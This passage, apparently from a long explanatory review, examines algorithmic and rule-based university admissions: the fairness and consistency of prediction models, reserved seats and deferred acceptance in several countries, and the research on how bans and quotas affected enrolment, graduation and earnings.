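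Their evidence supports the first half of that claim better than the second. They measure merit by test scores and the university's past decisions, neither of which shows how students would do once admitted. The test scores were also already so close to the top that they had little room to rise, and about a third of recent applicants hadn't submitted any. Results may also differ at other universities. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025) found in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* that the effects of race and testing policies varied with how selective a college was.

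The same experiment revealed a problem that comparisons between groups can't detect. The researchers refitted the model 1,000 times, each time on a slightly different random sample of the same past applications, and recorded how often each applicant reached the top pool. They measured agreement with

self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / [M(M − 1)],

where M is the number of models, M₁ the number that put the applicant in the top pool and M₀ the number that didn't. If 975 of the 1,000 models agree about an applicant, the result is about 0.95, which the researchers took as the minimum for a consistent outcome.

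Only 9% of applicants were consistently in the top pool, and 60% were consistently outside it. For the other 31%, the outcome depended noticeably on the random sample. Because the pool holds 20% of applicants, more than half of its places in any one run went to applicants another run might have left out. When race was excluded, the share with inconsistent outcomes rose to 42%, and only 5% were consistently in the pool.

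### Danish degree completion

Denmark admits students largely by formula, which makes it easier to compare a model with the existing rules. Universities rank applicants by school grade average, and applicants can also ask staff to assess them for a second set of places. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* uses national records to predict who would finish their degree. Its main models use school transcripts and the chosen programme, but no protected attributes.

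Ranking students by grade average and programme gave an AUC of 0.646, meaning that a student who finished ranked above one who didn't about 65% of the time. A logistic regression using more detail from the transcripts reached 0.685, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, reached 0.696. Adding family background, application details and staff assessments raised the best model's AUC only to 0.705. Most of the improvement came from using the transcript more fully, and little came from a more complicated model or personal information.

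The researchers then simulated a 10% cut in places, in line with a recent Danish policy, with each programme turning away its lowest-ranked students. Among students admitted by grade average, those the models would have turned away had a completion rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than those the existing ranking would have turned away. Among students admitted through staff assessment, the difference was at least 6.5 points. The models were therefore better at identifying students who were less likely to finish. The simulation needs outcomes only for admitted students, so it avoids the selective labels problem, but it doesn't test whether the models would choose well among applicants whom universities had refused.

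The study tested the models for fairness by sex, immigrant background and socio-economic status. It found no significant violation of sufficiency, which is close to calibration, but the models failed versions of equalised odds and demographic parity for scores on nearly every attribute. The errors and lower scores generally went against disadvantaged groups, except that for sex they went against men. Chouldechova's identity and the related proofs predict this kind of conflict between criteria.

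The researchers couldn't apply these three tests to the existing rules, which rank applicants without predicting their chances, so they used ABROCA to compare the models with those rules. They found most models about as fair as current practice. One older kind of neural network did better on all three attributes, but its predictions were less accurate, at 0.674, than those of the logistic regression. A good ABROCA result doesn't mean that the cut in places would fall evenly.

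A more accurate score can be easier to manipulate. The most useful extra information was the list of programmes each applicant had applied for, in order of preference. Denmark leaves this list out of admissions decisions so that applicants can safely state their true preferences. If it counted towards the score, well-advised applicants could reorder their lists to score higher.

### The cost of equal selection rates

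A university could instead train a model to select each group at similar rates. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, did this with computer science applicants to the University of California, Irvine. Their model predicts the final score that staff gave each application. A second model, the adversary, tries to work out from that prediction whether the applicant has a low income, or is the first in the family to attend college. Training adjusts the first model to minimise

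prediction error − λ × adversary's error,

so it rewards predictions that staff scores support but that give away little about background. The weight λ rises when the groups' selection rates are further apart than a chosen target and falls when they are closer.

The preferred version of the new method was 82.5% accurate on 26,243 applications from 2018 to 2024. It selected low-income and other applicants at almost equal rates, with the lower rate 99% of the higher. Three competing debiasing methods were 75% to 79% accurate. On a smaller set of 4,442 applications, the new method was about 75% accurate, but the lower selection rate was only 89% of the higher. Some competing methods came closer to equal rates on this set but were less accurate.

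The main results don't include a model without debiasing, so readers can't tell how much the fairness rule reduced accuracy. The near-perfect ratio is also doubtful. If the lower rate is 99.25% of the higher, the two can't differ by more than 0.75 percentage points, yet the paper reports a gap of 3.2. The two figures may come from different outputs.

Exact demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable when base rates differ. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague cite a proof that the average error rate of the two groups is then at least half the gap between their base rates. In the example of 200 students, with base rates of 60% and 40%, the average error rate is at least 10%. Even a college that could recognise every capable student would have to turn away ten from group A and place ten from group B who would fail, or make as many mistakes in some other way. In the Irvine study, however, an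 "error" is a departure from the staff's score, so some errors would be improvements if staff underrated poorer applicants.

### Essays and language models

Essays can reveal protected attributes that have been deleted from an application form. Lee, Harvey and colleagues cite work by Alvero and others in which even simple text models could distinguish essays by students of different genders and income levels. They also cite a study in which adding essay data to an admissions model improved the gender balance of the applicants it favoured but had no significant effect on racial diversity. A model that uses essays can therefore still favour or disadvantage particular groups, even if it isn't given protected attributes.

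Recommendation letters raise the same concern. In GRADE, words such as "research" and "award" predicted admission, while "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. If referees tend to praise men's research and women's coursework, a model will score women lower even if it isn't given applicants' sex. Statements of purpose didn't improve GRADE's predictions, so Waters and Miikkulainen left them out.

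Newer language models can score essays by following written instructions as well as by imitating past readers. Virginia Tech's essay model learned from both past essays and a scoring guide, and a second person reads the essay when the model's score and the first reader's differ by more than two points. This check misses any bias that the model and the reader share. If readers have always marked down essays about paid work by a point, and the model has learned to do the same, the scores will match and no second person will read the essay.

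A better test would change one clue to an applicant's background in an essay, such as the applicant's name or a parent's job, and have the model score both versions. The experiment in which chatbots formed project teams varied names in this way. Essays contain many more clues than a class list, so removing names would not be enough to hide an applicant's background.

The number of universities that need such tests is uncertain. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey suggesting that about half of American admissions offices used AI tools by 2023, but those tools could do anything from answering emails to scoring essays. The federal investigation that the House committee requested in September 2026 could produce a clearer count, especially if investigators separate tools that sort files from those that influence who gets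 in.

### Whether officers follow the score

Universities usually defend these tools by pointing out that people make the final decision, which protects applicants only if officers can resist a misleading score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2022. They built two models of past decisions that were about equally accurate, one trained on one year of applications and the other on two. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 produced by one of the models, chosen at random, and didn't know which.

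The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 points. Among applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, and the researchers found no clear effect among minority or first-generation applicants.

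Lee and colleagues say the results rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But even a rise from 4% to 5% would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that officers weren't simply following the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no influence.

The experiment also included a score in both halves, so it can't show what would happen without one. If both models underrated the same group, comparing them would not reveal it. Officers saw only one score, with no sign that another model disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to an explicit warning that a prediction was uncertain.

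The score had no cut point, and the university told officers to treat it as a rough guide to which files to read first. GRADE had more influence, because its score determined whether an applicant got a full reading. Evidence from outside education suggests that human discretion can reduce or increase racial disparities. Research cited by Lee and colleagues found that child welfare staff in one American county made decisions with a smaller racial gap than their algorithm would have produced alone. In Kentucky, judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations with harsher decisions more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones.

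### How limited seats affect predictions

A model of past decisions can also go wrong because different people apply each year. Suppose a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, and fills any remaining seats with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department can admit her and a violinist it would otherwise have refused, in place of two bassists. Her application changes the results of three other people, whose own applications have not changed.

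Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, show that ordinary models can't represent such a rule. A model that compares each score with a fixed cut point works only if there is no limit on seats. A model that ranks applicants and takes the top few works with limited seats, but only if the school uses a single ranking. If a school fills half its seats by English marks and half by maths marks, no single score will always give the right answer, because a new applicant who is strong in English displaces a different person than a new applicant who is strong in maths would.

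They tested this with applicants to 199 New York City high school programmes, using the city's published rules to work out who would get in. They trained models on the 2021 applicants, then gradually replaced those applicants with the ones from 2022. Where a school used a single ranking, the models' accuracy barely fell. It fell more where a school combined several rankings, for instance to admit students with low, medium and high grades or to set seats aside for a diversity programme. The models also became less accurate for the 2021 applicants they had trained on, because those students now faced different competition.

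These were simulations of published rules, and admissions officers who weigh essays and interviews may be even harder to predict. The results suggest that a university that tries to balance its class will get less reliable scores from a model that predicts its admissions decisions from past ones. A model that predicts student success avoids much of this problem, because an applicant's chance of graduating depends far less on who else applied. The university would still have to adjust its cutoff each year to fit the number of seats.

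## Quotas, reserved seats, percentage plans and neighbourhood tiers

A university can admit more students from a group without changing anyone's score by setting seats aside for the group, or by comparing applicants only with others from the same school or neighbourhood. Many countries and cities build such rules into a central system that assigns all applicants at once, often using a procedure called deferred acceptance.

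### Deferred acceptance

The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the procedure in 1962. Each applicant lists schools in order of preference, and each school ranks applicants by priority, which might depend on test scores, a lottery or home address. A computer then runs these steps:

1. Every applicant without a provisional seat applies to their favourite school among those that haven't yet rejected them.
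2. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is already holding. It provisionally keeps the ones with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. The first two steps repeat until there are no more rejections, and the provisional seats become final.

Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, gives an example with four students. School X has two seats and ranks the students Diya, Alp, Cora, Banu. School Y has one seat and ranks them Alp, Cora, Banu, Diya. School Z has one seat. Alp and Banu prefer X, then Y; Cora prefers X, then Z; and Diya prefers Y, then X.

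| Round | New applications | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alp, Banu and Cora to X; Diya to Y | X rejects Banu |
| 2 | Banu to Y | Y rejects Diya |
| 3 | Diya to X | X rejects Cora |
| 4 | Cora to Z | None |

Cora holds a seat at X for two rounds before losing it to Diya, who applied later but has higher priority. Under the system Boston used until 2005, each round's acceptances were final, so Diya would have kept the seat at Y. Banu, who has higher priority at Y, would not have got that seat because she listed X first.

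Deferred acceptance guarantees that nobody loses a seat at a school to someone with lower priority there, a property economists call "no justified envy". No other assignment with this property would give any applicant a school they like better. Applicants also gain nothing by misstating their preferences.

The guarantee can block swaps that would help two applicants and take nothing from anyone else. Suppose Alp and Banu each have a seat at the other's favourite school. If Cora also wants Alp's favourite school and has higher priority there than Alp, the swap would break the guarantee, even though Cora gets no seat there either way.

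The guarantee is also only as fair as the priorities, so a biased test still produces a biased assignment. Rules about group representation change the second step, in which each school decides whom to keep.

### Hard quotas and reserved seats

A hard quota fixes numbers regardless of demand. It might cap how many majority students a school can take, or keep seats for a minority even if those seats stay empty. With reserved seats, members of a named group have priority for a set number of seats, but other applicants can usually take any the group doesn't fill.

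A cap on majority students can hurt the minority students it is meant to help. Suppose school X has two seats and school Y has one. Ann and Ben are majority students who prefer X, and Carla is a minority student who prefers Y. Without a cap, all three get their first choice. If X can take only one majority student and Ann has priority, Ben applies to Y instead. If he has priority over Carla there, she ends up at X, and both of them are worse off. Reserving a seat at X for a minority student would have done no harm, because Ben could have taken it when no minority student applied.

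*College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges* (Aygün and Bó, 2020) cites a proof that caps on majority students can make every minority student worse off, and later work finding that reserved seats sometimes do the same.

### Which seats to fill first

Suppose 15 applicants compete for ten seats, four of which are reserved. The applicants eligible for the reserved seats rank 2nd, 5th, 9th, 12th, 14th and 15th.

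If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to the applicants ranked 2, 5, 9 and 12. The six open seats then go to the highest-ranked remaining applicants, none of whom is eligible for a reserved seat. If the school fills the open seats first, they go to the top six applicants, including the eligible applicants ranked 2 and 5. The reserved seats then go to the applicants ranked 9, 12, 14 and 15.

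| Rule | Eligible applicants admitted | Other applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | 3 of 6 (50%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Reserved seats first | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Open seats first | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

Filling reserved seats first guarantees the eligible group a minimum number of places. If a school reserves four seats and three eligible applicants would have got in anyway, those three count towards the four, so the reserve adds only one person. Filling open seats first adds the reserved seats to whatever the group wins in open competition. If the group wins two of the open seats, it gets six places in total, and a school that fills reserved seats first would have to reserve six seats to get the same result.

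A minimum guarantee can have no effect. In another of Sönmez's examples, 100 men and 100 women with identical scores compete for 100 places, 30 of them reserved for women. Women get 65 places if the open places are filled first, but if the reserved places are filled first they get 50, the same number as with no reserve.

Either order can be reasonable. In the ten-seat example, filling reserved seats first happens to produce demographic parity, while filling open seats first overshoots it. A school that wants to compensate a group for past exclusion might prefer to fill open seats first. The danger is that officials announce the number of reserved seats but leave the order to a programmer.

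### Boston's walk zones

In 1999 Boston's school authorities decided that children living in a school's walk zone would have priority for half of its seats instead of all. The press and officials presented this as a compromise between families who wanted neighbourhood schools and those who wanted a wider choice.

When Boston adopted deferred acceptance in 2005, its programmers treated each school as two smaller schools, one with walk-zone priority and one without. The procedure required a ranking of the two halves for each student. Families had no preference between them, so the programmers had every student apply to the walk-zone half first, which filled the reserved seats first.

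A single lottery number broke ties for both the walk-zone half and the open half of the seats. Neighbourhood children with good numbers took the walk-zone seats, so those still competing for open seats mostly had bad numbers. At popular schools, neighbourhood children got almost none of the open seats and about half of the seats overall.

*The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) found that the outcome was nearly identical to having no neighbourhood priority. Reversing the order, with the same number of reserved seats, would have moved the outcome almost three-quarters of the way from no priority to priority for every seat.

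The discovery came during a long public argument over school assignment. Supporters of neighbourhood schools wanted the city to correct the order, and supporters of wider choice wanted to leave it alone. In March 2013 the superintendent recommended dropping walk-zone priority because, contrary to what people believed, it wasn't helping children attend schools near home. The school committee agreed. Sönmez, who testified in favour of a correction, suspects that some opponents liked the old version because it only looked like a concession.

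People outside Boston share this misunderstanding. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) asked 1,013 members of an American survey panel to choose between reserve policies. Participants often ignored the order in which seats are filled, and so failed to distinguish a minimum guarantee from a policy that gives a group additional seats.

### India's two kinds of reservation

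Indian public universities use both orders at once. They fill the open seats before those reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes and, since 2019, for poorer applicants outside those groups. An applicant from a Scheduled Caste (the official term for castes once treated as untouchable) who scores high enough for an open seat takes it without using up a reserved one. Universities also guarantee women and disabled people a minimum number of places within each category, including the open one, but applicants who would have got in anyway count towards that minimum.

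Central universities reserve 15% of seats for Scheduled Castes and 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, roughly in line with their shares of the population. These quotas therefore approximate demographic parity, measured against the whole population instead of the applicants. They set a floor, since members of these groups can also win open seats.

Combining the two policies caused problems for 25 years. Under a procedure the Supreme Court set out in 1995, if too few women won open seats, only women from outside the reserved castes and tribes could make up the shortfall. Suppose the open category is one woman short, a Scheduled Caste woman with 70 marks has just missed a seat in her own category, and a woman from no reserved group has 65. The woman with 65 marks gets the seat, though the Scheduled Caste woman could have won it by hiding her caste.

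Sönmez describes the many lawsuits that followed. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that women from every category must be eligible for the open seats. The simple fix is to fill the open seats first, considering applicants from every category and meeting the minimum number of women, and then fill each reserved category's seats the same way from its own applicants. No woman then gains by hiding her caste. Applicants can still submit false certificates, and family income is probably easier to misstate than caste.

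### Brazil's overlapping quotas

A 2012 law required Brazil's federal universities to reserve half of the seats in every programme for students from public secondary schools. Half of the reserved seats were for students from low-income families. Within each income group, the share for Black, mixed-race and indigenous students had to match their share of the state's population. The law therefore combined demographic parity by race within the reserved half with fixed shares for income and school type.

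The education ministry turned the law into five separate pools. In a state where minorities are 25% of the population, a programme with 80 seats would divide them like this:

| Pool | Seats |
|---|---|
| Public school, low income, minority | 5 |
| Public school, low income | 15 |
| Public school, minority | 5 |
| Public school only | 15 |
| Open to all | 40 |

Each applicant competed only in the pool that matched the characteristics they claimed. The ministry seems to have assumed that students with more disadvantages would have lower marks. When they didn't, the pool for the most disadvantaged students could be the hardest to get into.

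Aygün and Bó illustrate the problem with a programme that has one seat in each of the four reserved pools. Two students qualify on all three grounds and compete for the same seat, so the one with lower marks is rejected. Her marks are higher than those of the students who win the other three reserved seats. If she hides her minority status, she moves to the low-income pool and gets in.

They then compared the lowest successful marks in each pool for all 3,187 programmes that used these rules in the central admissions system in 2013. In 1,730 of them (54%), at least one pool had a higher cut point than a pool requiring fewer disadvantages. Most commonly, in 935 programmes, low-income minority students needed an average of 12 more points than minority students who didn't claim low income. In 51 programmes, the pool for students with all three disadvantages had a higher cut point than the open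 one. Most cut points lay between 500 and 750, so a 12-point difference could easily decide a close case. The data didn't include rejected applicants, so they can't be used to count the students who lost a seat this way, but some probably did, since there were almost 14 candidates per seat.

Aygün and Bó proposed considering students for every pool they qualify for, so that claiming an extra disadvantage could never hurt their chances. Brazil has since moved in this direction. From 2024, all applicants compete for open seats first, and those who miss out then compete for the reserved seats that fit their profile (O Mundo Diplomático, 2024). A Senado Federal text had argued that it made no sense to exclude applicants who would have won an open seat just because they had opted for the quotas. According to the Brazilian government (2025), 11,806 quota applicants got in through open seats in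 2024 and 26,515 in 2025.

The change also turned Brazil's reserve from a separate competition into a policy that adds seats, as with caste in India. Applicants now gain much less by hiding a disadvantage, but they can still gain by inventing one. They must document their income and schooling, while race depends on self-declaration, so many universities use committees to verify it. Zeidan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) say in *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* that this practice has no American counterpart. A family could also move a child from a private school to a public one for the three years that count.

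Using several attributes avoids one problem with a quota based on race alone. In the model by Tang and colleagues, a race-only quota leaves fewer unreserved seats, so a poor majority applicant can face a higher cutoff than a rich minority applicant. This becomes more likely as the quota grows and as the gap in preparation between rich and poor regions narrows.

### Scholarship holders on Parcoursup

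Regional education authorities set a minimum share of scholarship holders for each programme on Parcoursup, France's national platform for university applications. Scholarship holders are pupils whose families receive a means-tested grant during secondary school. The authorities take account of how many of a programme's applicants hold scholarships, so the rule approximates demographic parity among applicants, with groups defined by family income.

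Each programme ranks its applicants, and Parcoursup then reorders the list so that every point in it meets the minimum share of scholarship holders. In the ten-seat example with a minimum of 40%, the order of offers would start 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, 9, 6, 12, 7, 8. Four of the first ten are scholarship holders, as they would be if reserved seats were filled first. A programme doesn't know in advance how far down its list it will have to go. Reordering keeps scholarship holders' share of offers at or above the minimum wherever the programme stops, but it can't control who accepts.

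French applicants don't rank their choices in the main round. Programmes make offers, and applicants hold one at a time while they wait for others. This resembles deferred acceptance with the schools proposing, which in theory gives applicants their worst assignment among those without justified envy. In practice, having students propose instead may make little difference. Turkey's university admissions used an equivalent procedure, and when officials reran the 1997 round with students proposing, the result was the same for more than a million applicants, according to Sönmez.

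Scholarship status comes from official records, so it is hard to fake. But it has a sharp cutoff, so a pupil whose family earns slightly too much for a grant gets no help.

### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

Chicago's selective public high schools consider applicants' neighbourhoods in admissions. The school district scores each census tract on measures such as family income, adults' education and home ownership, then sorts the tracts into four tiers with similar numbers of school-age children. Each school fills 30% of its seats by grades and test scores alone. It divides the other 70% equally among the tiers and fills each share with that tier's highest scorers.

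A school with 200 seats would fill 60 by score and give 35 to each of the four tiers. If 30 of the 60 go to the richest tier and 15, 10 and 5 go to the others, the final totals from richest to poorest are 65, 50, 45 and 40. The result lies between pure ranking by score and demographic parity across neighbourhoods. Filling the open seats first helps the poorest tier. If the tier seats were filled first, its strongest applicants would take its 35 seats, and the rest would win few of the open ones.

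A family can gain an advantage under neighbourhood tiers by using a relative's address in a poorer tract or by moving there, and a well-off family that already lives in a poor tract benefits without doing anything. Tiers are an indirect way to pursue racial diversity. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, notes that neighbourhood and school are imperfect indicators of an applicant's race, so rules based on them are less effective for that purpose than considering race itself.

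### The Texas percentage plan

A 1997 Texas law guaranteed students in the top 10% of their high school class a place at any state university. So many of these students chose the University of Texas at Austin that the state later let it limit these admissions to 75% of its places for Texans. For students entering in 2026, the university set its threshold at the top 5%.

Percentage plans guarantee admission to the same share of each school's class, regardless of how its students compare with those at other schools. This is demographic parity, with the school a student attends as the attribute. As with ranking within schools for advanced courses, the effect on racial gaps depends on how segregated the schools are.

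In a class of 400, the top 5% is 20 students. A student ranked 25th at a strong school misses out but might rank 10th at a weaker school of the same size. Moving there would guarantee her a place and push the student ranked 20th out of the top 5%. Students can also choose courses that protect their class rank instead of those that would teach them most. Checking documents won't prevent either tactic, because neither involves lying.

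### Recent proposals

Chile has a newer version of Brazil's overlap problem. Its central school system gives disadvantaged students priority for up to 15% of seats, and some academically demanding schools also reserve seats for high performers. The two reserves use different rankings of students. Suppose a school has one seat of each kind, and Ana qualifies for both while Luis qualifies only for the seat for disadvantaged students. If Ana takes that seat, Luis could miss out on a place, and there may be no eligible student left for the academic seat. If Ana gets the academic seat instead, Luis can take the other, and both reserved seats go to eligible students.

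Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026), in *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, propose a form of deferred acceptance that keeps a selection only if the school can still make the fullest possible use of its reserved seats. They reconstructed nine years of Chilean admissions and found 127 cases in which a programme ran both reserves in a given year. In 25 of these cases, the existing system fell short of the fullest possible use, by 285 seats in total. Reversing the order of the two reserves would have increased the shortfall to 962 seats across 104 cases.

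These figures overstate the harm to students. For 264 of the 285 seats, the programme had rejected nobody whose admission would have reduced the shortfall, so the problem was which kind of seat admitted students held. One version of the new method would have changed only 89 of 3.8 million assignments. Changing the order of the reserves had a larger effect, altering 1,185 assignments under the new method. Most affected students who qualified for only one reserve did better when the other was filled first, because students who qualified for both were then more likely to take seats in that one. Doğan and colleagues tested their method only on past data.

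A proposal from December 2025 tries to avoid displacing anyone. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, would first admit students by raw score as usual. The university would then add seats for applicants who reach the same cut point after a correction for family background:

corrected score = raw score + α × (0.5 − S),

where S is the applicant's position in the national distribution of socioeconomic status, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, and α sets the size of the correction. With α at 15, a student at the 10th percentile gains 15 × 0.4 = 6 points.

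Lee simulated this with the maths scores of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds in the PISA test. The top tenth, 638 students, scored above 666.6. The correction added four students when α was 5, six when it was 10 and nine when it was 15, all from the poorer half. Lee attributes the small numbers to a shortage of disadvantaged students near the cut point, but they also reflect small corrections, since even the highest α was modest compared with the achievement gap between richer and poorer students.

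Lee's study did not test the method in a real admissions round, and its simulation can't show whether the extra students would succeed at university. Their raw scores were all below the cut point, so calling the method "merit-preserving" assumes that corrected scores measure ability better than raw scores. If they do, the method moves closer to equal opportunity. Lee wants universities to use verified government records, which would make it harder for families to understate their income. A continuous correction also avoids the sharp boundary of the French rule. But the extra seats need funding, and a university that can't expand would have to take them from other applicants, which the method is designed to avoid.

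## What admissions rules did to enrolment, graduation and earnings

Within a year, a new admissions rule changes who gets in, but its effects on degrees and earnings take much longer to appear, so the best evidence on those outcomes comes from rules that changed in the 1990s. Researchers studying the 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions can so far report only where students enrolled.

### California's ban on racial preferences

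In 1996 California voters passed Proposition 209, which ended racial preferences at the state's public universities from the 1998 intake. The preferences had been large. According to Bleemer (2021), *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209*, Berkeley combined grades and test scores into an academic index with a maximum of 8,000. One set of rules guaranteed admission above 7,150 for most applicants and above 6,500 for underrepresented minorities, who were nearly all Black or Hispanic.

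Bleemer told WSHU (2023) that Black and Hispanic enrolment at Berkeley and UCLA, the two most selective campuses, fell by about 40% in the first year. Enrolment at the less selective campuses showed no net change. Minority students who did not get into the top campuses went to less selective ones, and those with lower scores moved down in turn, a pattern economists call a cascade.

Bleemer linked all Californians who applied to the University of California as first-years between 1994 and 2002 to national degree records and to their wages in the state up to 2017. Bleemer used difference-in-differences to compare minority applicants' outcomes with those of White and Asian applicants who had similar grades and test scores.

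| Result for minority applicants | Kind of effect | Change after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, UCLA or San Diego | Access | −7.6 points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years | Outcome | −0.7 points (may be chance) |
| The same, lowest quarter by academic index | Outcome | −4.3 points |
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or maths | Outcome | −1.0 point |
| Graduate degree | Outcome | −1.3 points |
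| Average wages, ages 24 to 34 | Outcome | −5% |

Many of these applicants would have gone to the same university with or without the ban, so the effect on those who went to a different one because of it was probably much larger than the averages. But up to a fifth of each estimate could reflect gains among White and Asian applicants instead of losses among minorities.

The wage result is less certain than the others because minority applicants' wages were already falling relative to other applicants' before 1998. Bleemer adjusted for this by ranking each applicant's wages among those of college-educated Californians of the same ethnicity, and still found a drop of about one percentile, or roughly $1,900 a year. Hispanic applicants accounted for the drop. Black applicants lost at least as much access to selective campuses, but their wages did not clearly fall. The estimate for this smaller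 group is imprecise.

The ban also discouraged about 250 Black and 900 Hispanic students from applying each year. Almost 80% of them would probably have been admitted to at least one campus. The main estimates exclude these students.

### The mismatch debate

Some critics of racial preferences expected the ban to help minority students. According to the mismatch hypothesis, preferences place some students at universities where they do worse than they would have done elsewhere. For example, a student who is among the least prepared in Berkeley's chemistry classes might give up on science, even though she would have finished a chemistry degree at Riverside. Low grades at Berkeley wouldn't prove that she would have done better at Riverside, because she might have struggled there too.

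Peter Arcidiacono, the economist who testified against Harvard, and three colleagues offered evidence for the hypothesis in *Affirmative action and university fit* (2014). Minority graduation rates at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. Some campuses were better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, so the researchers concluded that the ban had sorted minority students more efficiently. They attributed only 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to better sorting.

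Bleemer replies that the rise reflects a change in which students enrolled. The earlier researchers had only coarse test scores and school grades, so students who looked equally prepared before and after the ban may not have been. When Bleemer used the exact scores and grades, the effect disappeared. Following applicants wherever they went also avoids being misled by a university's graduation rate, which can rise simply because the university stops admitting students who were less likely to finish.

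The case for mismatch is stronger in science. A student can switch from chemistry to history and still graduate, so preferences could reduce science degrees without reducing degrees overall. Bleemer acknowledges that several earlier studies, including another by Bleemer, linked attending a more selective university to a lower chance of earning a science degree.

After the ban, minority applicants earned fewer science degrees. Bleemer also examined transcripts from five campuses to see who continued from one introductory science course to the next. Before the ban, minority students earned grades 0.42 points lower than other students in these courses and were 11.2 percentage points less likely to continue. Differences in preparation before university accounted for both gaps.

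The ban moved minority students to campuses where their test scores ranked about four percentiles higher in their science classes. If having lower scores than their classmates had held them back, their grades and persistence should have improved, but neither did. The margin of error allows for a gain in persistence of up to 3.5 points, so a modest mismatch effect remains possible. The transcript data did not cover UCLA and San Diego, two of the three most selective campuses, where mismatch would be easiest to find.

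Averages can hide individual students whom a preference harmed. Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, points out that well-informed students shouldn't lose from a preference, because they can turn down an offer if they know they would do better elsewhere, but some students may lose because they lack that information. Telling applicants how similar students have fared in each subject would therefore address mismatch without taking away anyone's place.

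### Students who lost places

When a selective university admits more students from one group, it has fewer places for others. The effects on graduation and earnings may not cancel out, however, because a student who loses a place may have a good alternative.

Bleemer studied 6,086 applicants to Berkeley in 1996 and 1997 who were not from underrepresented minorities and whose index scores were close to the threshold for guaranteed admission. Berkeley admitted nearly everyone just above the threshold and about half of those just below it. Applicants just below it ended up at similarly good universities, were about as likely to go to graduate school, and earned about as much in their early thirties as those just above it. The estimates can't rule out a moderate benefit from getting into Berkeley. These were also strong applicants with offers elsewhere, who may have lost less from being rejected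 than others would.

The Texas percentage plan had similar results. *Winners and Losers?* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2023) used state education and employment records to compare students before and after the plan. Highly ranked students at disadvantaged schools, who gained access to the top public universities, became more likely to attend college and to graduate. Lower-ranked students at advantaged schools shifted to less selective colleges, but their overall enrolment rates, graduation rates and earnings didn't fall.

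An earlier version of the study also found some evidence that the students who gained access earned more seven to nine years after college. The summary of the published version mentions only their gains in enrolment and graduation, so the earnings gain is less certain.

Evidence from India is less reassuring about the students who lose places. Bleemer cites two studies of caste quotas there. Bagde, Epple and Taylor (2016) examined more than 200 engineering colleges and found that quotas helped the students they targeted, with no sign that poor preparation harmed them. Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan (2010) studied applicants to engineering colleges in one state and found that admission raised the earnings of lower-caste students, which contradicts the mismatch hypothesis. But they estimated that the upper-caste applicants displaced by the quotas would have gained nearly twice as much. The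 quotas moved opportunities to poorer families but somewhat reduced total earnings.

The difference may depend on what rejected applicants can do instead. A student who narrowly fails to get into Berkeley can go to UCLA, while an Indian applicant who doesn't get an engineering place may not have an equally good option. Researchers therefore have to measure how much one group loses when another gains separately for each country.

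### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

Chicago's selective high schools replaced racial quotas with neighbourhood tiers. Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, used the city's applicant data to compare the two policies. Admitting students by tier lowers average entrance scores at the top schools. A racial quota that produced the same diversity would have avoided about three-quarters of that reduction. If the tiers lowered the average by four points, for example, the quota would have lowered it by only one.

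The tiers lower scores more because they also help White students in poor areas and do little for Black and Hispanic students in richer ones. An earlier version of the study found that some other race-neutral rules were more efficient than Chicago's, but none could restore minority students' former share of places without a substantial loss in scores. This comparison assumes that racial diversity is the aim, and a city that cares mainly about family income might accept the lower scores.

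Entrance scores also describe only who gets in. A 2020 study by Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre compared later outcomes for applicants just above and below the cut points. Students from poorer neighbourhoods who got into a selective school did no better on tests, earned lower grades, and were less likely to go on to a selective college. Bleemer cites this as evidence of mismatch, but it could also reflect ranking. A student who learns the same amount among stronger classmates may get lower marks, and colleges that consider grades or class rank will then favour her less. The Texas plan would make this worse, since it guarantees university places by class rank.

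Angrist, Pathak and Zarate, in *Choice and Consequence*, also compared Chicago applicants near the cut points. Applicants the tiers favoured gained nothing in reading, and their maths scores fell. But results were similar for applicants unlikely to benefit from the tiers and for students at the less selective of these schools. If preferences had caused the harm by admitting underprepared students, the harm should have been greater for those students and at the most selective schools.

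### Where students enrolled after the 2023 ruling

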